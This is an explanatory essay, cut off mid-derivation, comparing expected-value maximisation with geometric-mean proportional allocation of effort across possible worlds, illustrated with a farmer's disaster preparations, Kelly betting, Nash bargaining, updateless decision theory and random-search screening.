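# Dividing effort across possible worlds: expected-value maximisation and proportional allocation

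## What does it mean to divide effort across possible worlds?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know how things will turn out. Its standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. When an agent is deciding how to divide effort across several possible futures, following this rule usually means putting all the effort into one of them. A rival rule multiplies the outcomes together instead of adding them, and following it means dividing effort roughly in proportion to how likely each future is.

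Suppose a farmer has 100 spare hours before the growing season and knows that one of three disasters will strike: a drought, a flood or a plague of locusts. The disaster will destroy the whole harvest except what the farmer's preparations save. Wells help only in a drought, banks only in a flood, and nets only against locusts. The farmer puts the chance of drought at 50%, flood at 30% and locusts at 20%. Each hour spent on wells saves one sack of grain if there is a drought. Each hour spent on banks saves two sacks if there is a flood, and each hour spent on nets saves two if locusts come. How many hours should the farmer spend on each preparation?

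The farmer's three futures are possible worlds. A possible world is one complete way things might be, given what the agent knows when it chooses. In *Geometric UDT*, Abram Demski (2025) treats a world as a function that assigns true or false to every proposition. By this definition, "the drought" covers a vast number of worlds, which differ in details such as whether the farmer's cousin catches a cold. The farmer can treat all the drought worlds as one because these details don't affect the decision.

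The weight of a world is how much it counts in the decision. Weights sum to 1; here they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The leverage of a world is the payoff from one unit of effort there, which is one sack an hour in the drought and two in each of the other worlds. People easily confuse weight with leverage, because expected value depends only on their product. A farmer who puts all their effort into flood banks might think that floods are likely, or just that banks work well.

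A policy is a plan for what to do in each situation the agent might find itself in. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines it as a function from observations to actions, and counts anything the agent remembers as part of the observation. The farmer observes nothing useful before the hours run out, so the farmer's policy is three numbers that add up to 100. Putting all 100 hours into banks is a corner solution, which means that everything goes to one option and nothing to the others. Spending 50 hours on wells, 30 on banks and 20 on nets is a proportional allocation, which gives each world a share of effort equal to its weight, regardless of leverage.

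### A shared budget and separate budgets

The farmer, like a bettor, spends a single budget before finding out which world is actual. In *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority*, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant (2022) imagines having $100 and an offer to bet any part of it, at even odds, on a coin that has a 60% chance of landing heads. Betting the whole $100 on heads leaves $200 after heads and nothing after tails, an expected total of $120. Betting $60 on heads and $40 on tails amounts to a net bet of $20 on heads, which leaves $120 after heads and $80 after tails. This lowers the expected total by $16, to $104, but guarantees that the bettor ends with at least $80.

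Other problems look similar but have a different structure. Suppose a volunteer is about to learn whether her charity's campaign can still succeed. Each hour she gives will achieve a great deal if it can and very little if it can't. She will have 20 free hours a week in either world, and she can't move hours from one to the other. Her policy therefore sets a separate number of hours for each world, up to 20 in each. She might work 20 hours if the campaign can succeed and none if it can't.

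Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the effort that goes to each world. With a shared budget B, like the farmer's, x₁ + x₂ + … = B, so more effort for one world means less for another. With separate budgets, each x can be anything from zero to the time available in that world, regardless of the others. The volunteer could work all 20 hours in each world, and her only reason not to is that she also wants evenings off, so she trades work against rest within each world.

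This affects what a "proportional" answer could be. Giving the hopeful world a weight of 0.3 does not imply that the volunteer should work 30% of her hours there, because the worlds have no common total of hours to share. A result about the farmer therefore does not apply to her without further argument. Much of that argument will concern whether extra rest in one world can make up for lost rest in another, which depends on what she wants and cannot be settled by counting hours.

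### Weight as probability, weight as caring

For droughts and coins, it is natural to read the weights as probabilities. *Probabilities are not the right concept* (David Matolcsi, 2026) describes carrying an umbrella as a decision that helps the versions of oneself who live in worlds where it will rain and inconveniences the versions who live in dry ones. On this picture, the weights measure how much each version's interests count relative to the others'.

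In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai (2009) lists four things the weights might be. Perhaps only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one. Perhaps all the worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in. Perhaps some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is. Or perhaps all the worlds are real, and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each. Dai finds something arbitrary in all four. Weights held before seeing any evidence should express total ignorance, but any particular set of weights carries information, and it is hard to see where that information came from. Dai leans towards the last interpretation because people are at least allowed to care about things arbitrarily.

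A reader objected that if the weights only reflect how much a person cares about each world, that person might as well put all the weight on worlds where wishes come true. A reply in the same discussion asked whether anyone who saw a watertight proof that all possible worlds are real would start spending their money on lottery tickets. Presumably they wouldn't, which suggests that people already care more about orderly worlds. This answers the objection that people could choose any weights they like, but it doesn't explain why they care more about orderly worlds. *PSA*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, still objects to the caring view on the grounds that what is probable should not depend entirely on what somebody prefers. It also objects that the main alternative, an objective weighting that favours simple descriptions, seems to imply that people matter more when they are easier to locate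 in the universe.

The weights cannot be inferred from betting behaviour alone. Someone might prefer a bet that pays one dollar if there is no hyperinflation over a bet that pays ten dollars if there is, even if they don't think hyperinflation is unlikely, because, as Matolcsi points out, ten dollars buys very little during hyperinflation. The choice reflects each world's weight multiplied by its leverage, which here is the value of a dollar in that world.

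The arithmetic is the same on either reading, but the weights may respond differently to evidence. If they are probabilities, seeing a flood should take nearly all the weight away from the drought. If they measure caring, it is much less clear that an observation should change them, since finding oneself in one world is not obviously a reason to stop caring about what happens in another.

### Choosing a policy before looking

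An updateless agent follows the policy it judged best before observing which world is actual, whereas an updateful agent chooses afresh after each observation. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) introduced what became the standard test of the difference. Omega, who reliably predicts people's decisions and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the person for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the person $10,000, but only if they would have handed over the $100 on tails. The question is whether the person should pay once the coin has landed tails.

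Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing has an expected value of zero. Once the coin lands tails, paying only loses $100, because the $10,000 was available only if it landed heads. The updateful agent therefore refuses, while the updateless agent pays because it still gives the heads world its original weight of 0.5 after seeing tails.

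Dai turned this attitude into a general rule, updateless decision theory (UDT). As Demski and colleagues explain it, the agent asks what it would have wanted to commit to if it had considered in advance that it might end up in its current situation. They also use an example to show why the agent should compare whole policies instead of single actions. An agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of having done so, learns that this is the second round, and presses again. Pressing green both times earns $10, red both times earns $5, and one of each earns nothing. An agent that considers one press at a time may choose red because it expects its other press to be red, while an agent that compares whole policies presses green twice.

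An updateless agent's choices depend heavily on its starting weights. A reader of Nesov's post proposed a second being, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Let p be the weight of the worlds that contain this second being, and 1 − p the weight of those that contain Omega. Paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33.

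This makes no difference to the farmer, who has spent the hours before there is anything to observe, but it matters a great deal to the volunteer. If she is updateful and finds the campaign hopeless, she has only this week's evenings to think about. If she is updateless, she plans her hours in both worlds together, and may accept longer hours in the hopeful world in return for more rest in the hopeless one.

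### Adding payoffs and multiplying them

A policy produces one payoff in each world, and the agent needs some way of turning that list into a single score. Write the payoffs as x₁, x₂ and so on, and the weights as w₁, w₂ and so on. The two scores at issue are:

- arithmetic mean: w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …
- weighted geometric mean: x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × …

When the weights are probabilities, the arithmetic mean is the expected value. Payoffs of 4 and 16 with equal weights have an arithmetic mean of 10 and a geometric mean of 8, the square root of 4 × 16. If the 4 has a weight of three quarters, the two means fall to 7 and about 5.7. The geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, and the difference between them grows as the payoffs become more unequal. Payoffs of 0 and 20 with equal weights still have an arithmetic mean of 10, but their geometric mean is zero. Because zero to any positive power is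 zero, a single world with a payoff of zero makes the geometric mean zero even if its weight is one in a million.

Ranking policies by this score is geometric aggregation. It gives the same ranking as the weighted average of the logarithms of their payoffs, because a larger number has a larger logarithm. Garrabrant (2022), in *The Geometric Expectation*, prefers the product, partly because its unit makes sense. The geometric mean of several sums of money is a sum of money, whereas the average of their logarithms is in log dollars, which are hard to interpret.

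Four of the farmer's policies compare as follows.

| Hours on wells, banks, nets | Sacks saved in drought, flood, locusts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 0, 100, 0 | 0, 200, 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 33⅓, 33⅓, 33⅓ | 33.3, 66.7, 66.7 | 50 | 47.1 |
| 50, 30, 20 | 50, 60, 40 | 51 | 50.5 |

The arithmetic mean is highest for the banks, even though a drought is much more likely than a flood. The proportional split has the highest geometric mean of any division of the 100 hours; the proof comes later.

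Unlike expected value, geometric aggregation needs a zero point. A reader of Garrabrant's post illustrated this with a coin flip that pays either one cent or $100. The geometric mean of the two prizes is $1, an absurdly low price for the gamble. But for someone who already has $1,000, the possible totals are $1,000.01 and $1,100, whose geometric mean is $1,048.81, so the gamble looks worth nearly $49. Adding the same sum to every payoff never changes which policy has the highest arithmetic mean, but it can change which has the highest geometric mean. Eric Neyman, commenting on the same post, raised the harder problem that most things a person might want to maximise can be negative. Adding a constant can make them positive, but the recommendation then depends on the constant.

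The reverse is true for a change of units. If the farmer used sacks half the size to count only what survives a drought, every drought payoff would double. That could change which policy has the highest arithmetic mean. Every policy's geometric mean would grow by the same factor, so the ranking by geometric mean would stay the same.

### Bargaining between worlds

The product of payoffs also appears in Nash bargaining, a method named after the mathematician John Nash for choosing an outcome when parties want different things. Here the natural zero point is the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement, and each party's gain is measured from there. Among the outcomes that leave nobody worse off than disagreement, the method selects the one with the largest product of gains. (Without that restriction, two losses would multiply into a positive number.) Suppose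 two people can share $100 if they agree on a division. If they don't agree, the first gets nothing and the second gets $20 from elsewhere. If the first takes x dollars of the $100, the gains are x and 80 − x. Their product is largest at x = 40, so the first person gets $40 and the second gets $60. When the parties have unequal standing, each gain is raised to the power of that party's weight before the gains are multiplied.

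The parties can also be possible worlds, or the people one might turn out to be in them. If the disagreement point is a payoff of zero in every world, the weighted product of gains is the weighted geometric mean of the payoffs. Garrabrant treats the coin bet this way in *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority*, where the parties are the bettor's possible selves after heads and after tails, and zero means having no money. The result is the same as Kelly betting, which means choosing stakes to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth.

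The coin bet comes from *Geometric Rationality*, a series of eight posts that Garrabrant published in November and December 2022. The title is Garrabrant's name for a family of techniques that tend to maximise a geometric mean, including Nash bargaining and Kelly betting. Garrabrant also suggests that evolution inclined people towards such techniques, and that the habit of maximising expected value has drawn the LessWrong community too far away from them. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) makes an updateless agent's rival hypotheses the parties to the bargain, so that the agent cannot completely ignore any of them. Their disagreement point is what an updateful agent would have done. Demski calls the connection with Garrabrant's work "a bit weak" because the policy this bargain produces still maximises expected utility under some set of weights, while Garrabrant's approach gives up one of the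 axioms of expected utility theory.

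## Why does maximising expected value put everything on one world?

Suppose the farmer finds a better net, so each hour spent on nets now saves ten sacks instead of two if locusts come. The weights of drought, flood and locusts are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the leverages are now 1, 2 and 10. To save the most grain on average, the farmer should spend all 100 hours on nets, even though there is an 80% chance that no locusts will come.

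The same thing happens with almost any other numbers. If payoffs grow in proportion to effort, and one budget has to cover every world, then some allocation that puts the whole budget on one world always has the highest expected value.

### The proof

Let wᵢ be the weight of world i, vᵢ its leverage and xᵢ the share of the budget that goes to it. The shares cannot be negative, and they add up to 1. For each unit of budget, the expected value is

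w₁v₁x₁ + w₂v₂x₂ + w₃v₃x₃ + …

The farmer controls only the shares of the budget. The products of weight and leverage are fixed, and here they are 0.5 for drought, 0.6 for flood and 2.0 for locusts. The expected value is therefore an average of these three numbers, in which each number counts in proportion to its world's share. An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, and it equals that number only if the smaller ones don't count at all. So the whole budget should go to the world with the largest product. A mixture is optimal only if two worlds tie for the largest product, and then any division between those two is equally good.

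Each hour the farmer moves from wells to nets gives up half a sack of expected grain and gains two. This is as true of the last hour as of the first, so the farmer has no reason to stop until no hours are left on wells.

Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, gave the same proof for an investor dividing money among securities. He added that the result requires a ban on short selling (selling borrowed securities). Without the ban, the investor could sell unlimited amounts of the worse securities to buy more of the best one, so there would be no best portfolio. The farmer's case needs no such ban, because the hours spent on wells can't be negative.

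Mathematicians call this kind of problem a linear program. *Problem Set 2* (Diamandis, 2023), for a course on optimisation, includes this simple problem and a version in which each variable has its own upper and lower limits and there is no shared total. In that version, each variable takes whichever of its limits gives the better result, regardless of the others. The volunteer's problem has this second structure, so even with linear payoffs she would have no reason to move hours from one world to another.

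### Why leverage alone does not decide

All the hours go to the locust world because its product is the largest, but that would change if locusts were unlikely enough. Suppose the chance of locusts fell to 5%, while drought and flood kept their relative chances and rose to about 59% and 36%. The products would then be roughly 0.59 for drought, 0.71 for flood and 0.5 for locusts, so all the hours should go to flood banks. Nets would still save far more per hour than anything else if locusts came, but locusts would be too unlikely to justify them. The switch from nets to flood banks happens when the chance of locusts falls below about 7%.

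But a world with any weight above zero can get the whole budget if the leverage there is large enough. If a fourth disaster had a weight of one in a million, the whole budget would go to work against it instead of to the nets if an hour of that work saved more than about two million sacks.

### What any other split costs

The case for the corner is that every other split gives up expected value. The table compares three ways to spend the 100 hours.

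| Hours on wells, banks, nets | Sacks saved in drought, flood, locusts | Expected sacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 100 | 0, 0, 1,000 | 200 |
| 33⅓, 33⅓, 33⅓ | 33.3, 66.7, 333.3 | 103.3 |
| 50, 30, 20 | 50, 60, 200 | 83 |

Splitting the hours by weight yields 0.83 sacks an hour, compared with 2.0 for spending them all on nets. It is even worse than an equal split, because it puts the most hours into wells, which have the lowest expected value per hour.

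The difference adds up if the farmer faces the same choice many times. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expectation, because in the long run he is then certain to get ahead of anyone who divides it differently. A farmer who had a fresh 100 hours every year, and could store the surplus, would save about 200 sacks a year by always making nets, compared with about 83 by splitting the hours by weight.

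But this argument holds only if the stake is the same each time, whatever happened before. If the gambler reinvests his winnings, betting everything each time still gives the highest expected capital, but Kelly showed that he is certain to go broke if he continues indefinitely. Likewise, a farmer who starves in the first drought doesn't reach the later years that were supposed to make up for it.

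The same reasoning applies to donors choosing between charities. The EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* presents the argument that if a donor's first dollar does the most good at a certain charity, the second dollar should go there too, and so on until the money runs out. In *Giving your all* (1997), the economist Steven Landsburg argued that people who spread their donations often do so to feel good about giving, and that someone who really cared about the recipients would give only to the worthiest cause.

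Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, distinguishes choices for oneself from choices for other people. He argues that when choosing between gambles that affect other people's welfare, one should maximise their expected welfare and not be averse to risk. On this view, a farmer feeding only themselves may be allowed some caution that an aid agency is not. The case for the agency maximising expected welfare is most convincing if it helps a thousand farms whose disasters are independent of each other. With nets on every farm, about 200 farms would save 1,000 sacks each, and the agency could share the grain among the farms. If a single drought hit all thousand farms together, the agency would have no grain to share.

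Markowitz made much the same point about investments, whose returns he thought "too intercorrelated" for the risks to cancel out. He rejected the rule of maximising expected return because "diversification is both observed and sensible" and the rule never gives a reason to diversify. He proposed that investors should also treat variance, a measure of how widely the possible returns scatter around their average, as undesirable. His argument assumes that diversification is sensible, which someone who defends putting everything on one world will deny is always true. But it does help identify the main question, which is whether the thousandth sack is worth as much as the first.

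### How a small change moves the whole budget

With the old nets, the products were 0.5 for drought, 0.6 for flood and 0.4 for locusts, so all 100 hours went to flood banks. Suppose the farmer raises the chance of drought from 50% to 54% and lowers the chance of flood from 30% to 26%. The products become 0.54 for drought and 0.52 for flood, so all 100 hours move to wells. The whole plan changes because of a shift of four percentage points, and few farmers could estimate the chance of a flood that precisely.

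The plan is sometimes less fragile. The better nets would get all the hours as long as their leverage was above 3. At exactly 3 they would tie with the flood banks, and at 2.9 they would get no hours.

Near a tie, the choice matters very little to someone who cares only about expected value, because putting everything on either world is almost equally good. A farmer who builds banks when wells are slightly better expects 52 sacks instead of 54. The best plan jumps from one world to the other at the tie, but the best achievable expected value changes smoothly. The harvest in each world still depends heavily on the choice. In a drought, the wells would save 100 sacks and the banks none.

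Large errors lose more sacks. If the better nets really saved only one sack an hour, putting every hour into them would yield 20 expected sacks, while the split by weight would yield 47. Still, being unsure about the nets is not in itself a reason to split the hours. *The one charity theorem*, a blog post about donations, gives the standard reason, which is that an option's expected value already includes uncertainty about how much good it does. Suppose the farmer thinks the nets are equally likely to save ten sacks an hour or one. Their average leverage is then 5.5 and their product is 1.1, so the farmer should still spend every hour on them. Doubt about the nets is a reason to lower the estimate, perhaps further than feels natural, because the option that looks best is often one the farmer has overrated.

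### When an expected-value maximiser spreads

Everything so far assumes that the last hour of work achieves as much as the first. The simplest exception is a hard limit. If the farmer has only enough netting for 40 hours of work, those 40 hours should go to nets and the other 60 to banks, which have the next highest product. If banks also had a limit of 40 hours, the last 20 would go to wells. Another of Diamandis's exercises has this form, and the solution is always to fill the best option first and then work down the list.

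More often, returns shrink gradually. The first nets protect the best field, and later ones protect poorer fields. If a share xᵢ of the effort produces a payoff fᵢ(xᵢ) in world i, the marginal return fᵢ′(xᵢ) is the rate at which that payoff grows as the share increases. An expected-value maximiser should keep moving effort to the world where wᵢfᵢ′(xᵢ) is highest, which lowers the marginal return there and raises it in the worlds that lose effort. The maximiser should stop when wᵢfᵢ′(xᵢ) is equal in every world that gets effort and no higher in any world that gets none.

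People often assume that payoffs grow with the logarithm of effort, so that each doubling of effort adds the same amount. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that this is often roughly right for the expected benefits of working on a problem whose difficulty is unknown. If the payoff in each world is vᵢ log xᵢ, the marginal return is vᵢ/xᵢ. The farmer should then make wᵢvᵢ/xᵢ the same in every world, which means dividing effort in proportion to wᵢvᵢ. Kelly used the same mathematics to work out how a gambler should divide a stake.

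In the example, the products wᵢvᵢ add up to 3.1, and dividing each by that total gives 16% of the hours to drought, 19% to flood and 65% to locusts. The farmer now spreads the hours, but not in proportion to the weights, since drought is the most likely disaster and gets the smallest share. Shares of wᵢvᵢ match the weights only if the leverage is the same in every world. Maximising the geometric mean of the original payoffs gives shares equal to the weights, 50%, 30% and 20%, whatever the leverages are.

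The formula vᵢ log xᵢ also forces us to put some effort into every world with a positive weight and leverage, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and leaving one out would be infinitely bad. With a gentler curve, putting everything on one world can still be best. Let h be the hours spent on one preparation, and suppose it saves vk log(1 + h/k) sacks, using the natural logarithm. The first hour then saves about v sacks, as before, and the value of an extra hour has halved after k hours.

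- If k is 100, all the hours should still go to nets. Even at the end, an extra hour on nets is worth 1.0 expected sacks, while the first hour on banks is worth only 0.6.
- If k is 10, an extra hour on nets would be worth only about 0.18 expected sacks after 100 hours. The best plan is about 11 hours on wells, 15 on banks and 74 on nets.

So diminishing returns lead to spreading only if the budget is large enough to use up the best opportunities. *The one charity theorem* argues that a small enough budget should nearly always go to one place, because any smooth curve looks like a straight line over a short enough distance. The post allows exceptions, such as two charities that each need a small, known sum to reach a goal, but notes that donors who don't know how much others will give usually can't tell which donation will reach the goal, so the expected value of giving rises smoothly again.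 Snowden likewise finds that the most persuasive reasons to support several charities apply to large grant-making institutions and not to typical donors. The EA Forum entry adds that donors may change their minds as they see new evidence, so their money might reach several charities over the years even if each donation went to whichever looked best at the time.

Returns can also diminish after the harvest, because a hungry family gains more from its first sack than from its thousandth. A farmer who maximises the expected value of the family's welfare may therefore spread the hours even if every hour saves the same number of sacks. Economists call such a farmer risk-averse, with a concave utility function, which flattens out as wealth grows. According to *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice (2015)*, a preference for diversification and a concave utility function are equivalent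 within expected utility theory, but not in more general theories. Someone who still wants to spread their effort when the utilities already include all this has to give up one of the axioms behind expected utility.

How much a risk-averse agent spreads depends on how concave the utility function is. Konczer (2024), in *Statistical Games*, considers someone who must divide a stake between two outcomes, where the part on the correct outcome doubles and the rest is lost. If the first outcome has probability P, the best share to put on it is

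P^(1/γ) / (P^(1/γ) + (1 − P)^(1/γ))

where γ measures relative risk aversion. For a coin with a 60% chance of landing heads, a γ of 2 puts 55% of the stake on heads, a γ of 0.5 puts 69% there, and a γ of 0.1 puts 98% there. As γ approaches zero, every extra dollar becomes equally valuable and the whole stake goes on heads. When γ is exactly 1, utility is the logarithm of wealth, and the best share is 60%, the same as the probability of heads.

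## Why does a geometric mean divide effort by weight, and when does it not?

The farmer with the better nets has 100 hours to divide among three worlds with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and leverages of 1, 2 and 10 sacks an hour. Spending every hour on nets has the highest expected value, but its geometric mean is zero because nets save nothing in a drought or a flood. The plan with the highest geometric mean is 50 hours on wells, 30 on banks and 20 on nets. It saves 50, 60 or 200 sacks, depending on the disaster, for a weighted geometric mean of 69.7, or about 0.70 sacks per hour worked. The hours are proportional to the weights, and would be even if nets saved a thousand sacks an hour.

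### The derivation

The plan with the highest geometric mean is also the one with the highest weighted average of logarithms, which is easier to work with. If xᵢ is the share of the hours that goes to world i, the farmer has to maximise

w₁ log(v₁x₁) + w₂ log(v₂x₂) + w₃ log(v₃x₃)

while keeping x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1. With natural logarithms, a small increase in xᵢ raises this sum at the rate wᵢ/xᵢ. At the best allocation the rate must be the same in all three worlds, because otherwise the farmer could do better by moving a few minutes from a world with a low rate to one with a high rate. Call the common rate L. It is known as a Lagrange multiplier, and it measures how fast the score would rise if the budget grew. Since wᵢ/xᵢ = L in every world, xᵢ = wᵢ/L. The shares add up to 1 and so do the weights, so L must be 1, and each share equals its weight.

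Kelly used the general form of this result: if several positive numbers have a fixed total, a weighted sum of their logarithms is largest when the numbers are proportional to the weights.

There is a second proof, which also shows how much any other split costs. Take some other set of shares, y₁, y₂ and y₃, and divide its geometric mean by that of the proportional split. The leverages cancel, leaving

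(y₁/w₁)^w₁ × (y₂/w₂)^w₂ × (y₃/w₃)^w₃

This expression is the weighted geometric mean of the three ratios yᵢ/wᵢ, and their weighted arithmetic mean is y₁ + y₂ + y₃ = 1. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, so no other split can give a higher geometric mean than the proportional one. For an equal split the expression is 0.933, so dividing the hours equally gives the farmer a geometric mean about 7% lower.

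Under the geometric mean, small mistakes about the weights matter very little. Shifting four percentage points from flood to drought moved all 100 hours under expected value, but it moves only four hours under the geometric mean. A farmer who ignored the shift would lower the geometric mean by less than half a percent.

### Why leverage drops out

The logarithm of vᵢxᵢ is log vᵢ + log xᵢ. The farmer controls only the second part, and the first adds the same amount to every plan's score. Making nets five times as good therefore multiplies every plan's geometric mean by 5^0.2, or about 1.38, so the order of the plans can't change. The proportional split rises from 50.5 to 69.7, and the equal split from 47.1 to 65.0. Kelly made the same point about his gambler, who "ignores the posted odds in placing his bets!"

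Better nets don't justify more hours, because a geometric mean responds to percentage changes. A farmer who has spent 20 hours on nets will save 5% more from locusts by spending one more hour, whether each hour saves two sacks or ten. Better nets make the extra hour save more, but they raise the total saved in the same proportion.

An advantage of this is that the farmer doesn't have to decide how a sack in a drought compares with a sack in a flood. An expected-value maximiser needs that comparison, and an error in it can move all 100 hours from one world to another. But the farmer may know that much more is at stake in one world than in another, and the geometric mean ignores that knowledge. A fourth disaster with a weight of one in a million would get about a third of a second of the 100 hours, whether an hour's work against it saved one sack or a billion. Expected-value maximisation would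 give it all 100 hours if its leverage were large enough. Some people will see the geometric answer as sensible protection against far-fetched worlds, and others as a failure to consider the stakes.

The result depends on how payoffs grow with effort, though the growth doesn't have to be linear. If the harvest saved in every world grew with the square root of the hours, all the logarithms would halve and the best split would stay the same. But if returns diminish faster in one world than in another, the shares change. If the payoff in world i is proportional to xᵢ raised to the power kᵢ, the rate wᵢ/xᵢ becomes wᵢkᵢ/xᵢ, and the shares are proportional to wᵢkᵢ. If only the nets followed a square root, the farmer's best split would be about 56 hours on wells, 33 on banks and 11 on nets.

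A different problem arises in a world where nothing helps. If an earthquake would destroy the harvest whatever the farmer did, every plan would have a geometric mean of zero, and the farmer could not rank them. Harwood's *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics* replaces each zero with a tiny amount ε and compares the ratio of two plans' scores as ε shrinks. The earthquake then multiplies every plan's score by the same factor, which cancels, so the farmer can ignore the earthquake and divide the hours among the other worlds by weight. This method also ranks the corner solutions, which otherwise tie at zero. Putting every hour into wells ranks first because it leaves the farmer with nothing in worlds whose weights total 0.5, compared with 0.7 for banks and 0.8 for nets.

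The worlds must also share a budget. The volunteer's worlds don't, because she has 20 hours a week in each and can't move hours between them. If her payoff in each world grew with her hours there, the product would be largest when she worked all 20 hours in both, and her weights would make no difference.

### Rules between the corner and complete safety

Expected value and the geometric mean belong to one family of rules, which differ in how strongly they avoid risk. An agent has constant relative risk aversion if the percentage of its wealth that it is willing to risk doesn't depend on how wealthy it is. Its utility for a payoff x is x^(1−g)/(1 − g), where g measures the aversion, except that at g = 1 the utility is log x. (The number g is the γ in Konczer's formula for betting on a coin.)

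The shares follow by the same reasoning as before. An extra unit of effort in world i now adds expected utility at the rate wᵢvᵢ^(1−g)/xᵢ^g. Setting this equal in every world makes xᵢ proportional to

wᵢ^(1/g) × vᵢ^((1−g)/g)

Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister derived these shares in *Gambling and Rényi Divergence* (2019) for a gambler who divides all her money among the horses in a race. The farmer's shares are as follows.

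| g | Hours on wells, banks, nets | Sacks saved in drought, flood, locusts | Expected sacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 100 | 0, 0, 1,000 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 30, 22, 48 | 30, 43, 482 | 124 |
| 1 | 50, 30, 20 | 50, 60, 200 | 83 |
| 2 | 57, 31, 11 | 57, 63, 114 | 70 |
| no limit | 62.5, 31.25, 6.25 | 62.5, 62.5, 62.5 | 62.5 |

At g = 0.5, nets get the most hours because their leverage increases their share. At g = 2, their leverage reduces it, because a few hours on nets already save plenty of grain from locusts. An extremely cautious farmer ignores the weights and divides the hours to guarantee 62.5 sacks whatever happens. As g falls towards 0, the hours gradually shift to nets alone, and at g = 0.1 wells and banks get a combined 14 seconds.

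In *A resource theory of gambling*, Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim (2025) describe this family as a mixture of two simple strategies, one that follows the probabilities and one that makes the payoff certain. A farmer with a g of 2 is halfway between them, with each share proportional to the geometric mean of the two strategies' shares. When g is below 1, the farmer goes past the first strategy, further away from the second.

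Someone who likes risk has a g below zero, and Bleuler and colleagues proved that such a person should always put everything on one horse, which may not be the one with the highest expected return. As the taste for risk grows, the probabilities matter less, until the gambler bets on the horse with the longest odds. When the chance of locusts was 5%, banks had the highest expected value, but a farmer with a g of −1 would still make only nets.

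The shares equal the weights only when g is exactly 1, unless weight times leverage is the same in every world. Less likely worlds then have proportionally higher leverage, which gamblers call fair odds. Every risk-averse farmer facing fair odds would divide the hours by weight, because that split produces the same harvest in every world and no other split has a higher expected value. Kelly noted that bets in which the winners share the pool tend towards fair odds. So a person who divides a stake by probability might just be very cautious and facing fair odds, rather than maximising a geometric mean.

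Mathematics alone does not determine which g a person should use. As Arcos and colleagues recount, the economist Paul Samuelson objected to treating Kelly's strategy as right for every investor, because no single strategy can maximise every utility function. Grünwald (2000), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, gives an example in which the best strategy depends on how often a person plays. Someone who plays once in a lottery that pays the same odds on every number should, to maximise expected winnings, buy tickets only for the most likely number. If they reinvest everything over many rounds, they will almost certainly end up richer by dividing their money in proportion to the probabilities. Arcos and colleagues add that other values of g can suit a gambler who has a limited number of bets and may want the best chance of reaching a particular target. The strategy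 that achieves this belongs to the same family, with a g that depends on the target.

### Searching at random

Some problems lead to a g of 2 without anyone having chosen to be risk-averse. Suppose something is hidden in one of N places, and pᵢ is the chance that it is in place i. The searcher picks a place at random each time, choosing place i with probability qᵢ, and keeps no record of where they have already looked. If the object is in place i, finding it takes 1/qᵢ looks on average. The expected number of looks is therefore

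p₁/q₁ + p₂/q₂ + … + pN/qN

This is smallest when pᵢ/qᵢ² is the same for every place, which makes qᵢ proportional to the square root of pᵢ. The formula for g = 2 with equal leverages gives the same split, because utility at g = 2 is −1/x, and minimising the average of 1/qᵢ is the same as maximising the average of −1/qᵢ.

Press, in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, applied this to security checks that pick travellers for extra screening. For example, in Scientific American's *Face Value*, a traveller who seems nine times as likely as average to be a terrorist should be screened three times as often. Press also showed that choosing people in proportion to their probability does no better than ignoring the probabilities. The search takes N looks on average if qᵢ = pᵢ, since each term in the sum is then 1, and also if every qᵢ is 1/N. Proportional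 sampling is inefficient because it keeps checking the same innocent people who happened to look suspicious.

The difference can be large. Suppose there are 100 boxes, one of which has a 50% chance of containing a key, while the other 99 share the remaining 50% equally. If you sample by weight, you look in the likely box half the time and need 100 looks on average to find the key. If you use the square-root rule, you look there only 9% of the time and need about 60.

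Searchers who can remember where they have looked should instead open the most likely box first and then each of the others once, which takes 26 looks on average. Press compares random screening with this kind of orderly search, which would require an all-powerful authority to list everyone and work down the list. His rule is for cases where an orderly search is impossible or unacceptable.

Press also considers searchers who may look at the target and fail to recognise it. If sᵢ is the chance of recognising it in place i, the best qᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ/sᵢ, so places where the target is harder to recognise get extra looks. The expected-value maximiser would instead favour the places where effort is most effective.

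The square-root rule applies to searches in continuous space too. Snider (2010), in *Optimal random search for a single hidden target*, showed that it holds in any number of dimensions if the searcher has to get very close to the target to find it. But this result assumes that the searcher can jump anywhere, and *Optimal potentials for diffusive search strategies* (2016) finds a different formula for searchers who can only move to neighbouring positions.

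Like the farmer, a random searcher has a fixed total to divide among uncertain possibilities and does best by spreading it. But a searcher who divides looks among the possibilities in proportion to their weights gains nothing from knowing those weights, so a good reason to spread effort is not always a reason to spread it proportionally.

### When the payoff does not start at zero

So far the farmer has had no grain except what the preparations save. Now suppose there are already bᵢ sacks in world i before the farmer does any work. The payoff there is bᵢ + vᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is now the number of hours, and an extra hour raises the score at the rate wᵢvᵢ/(bᵢ + vᵢxᵢ). Setting this rate equal to L in every world that gets hours gives

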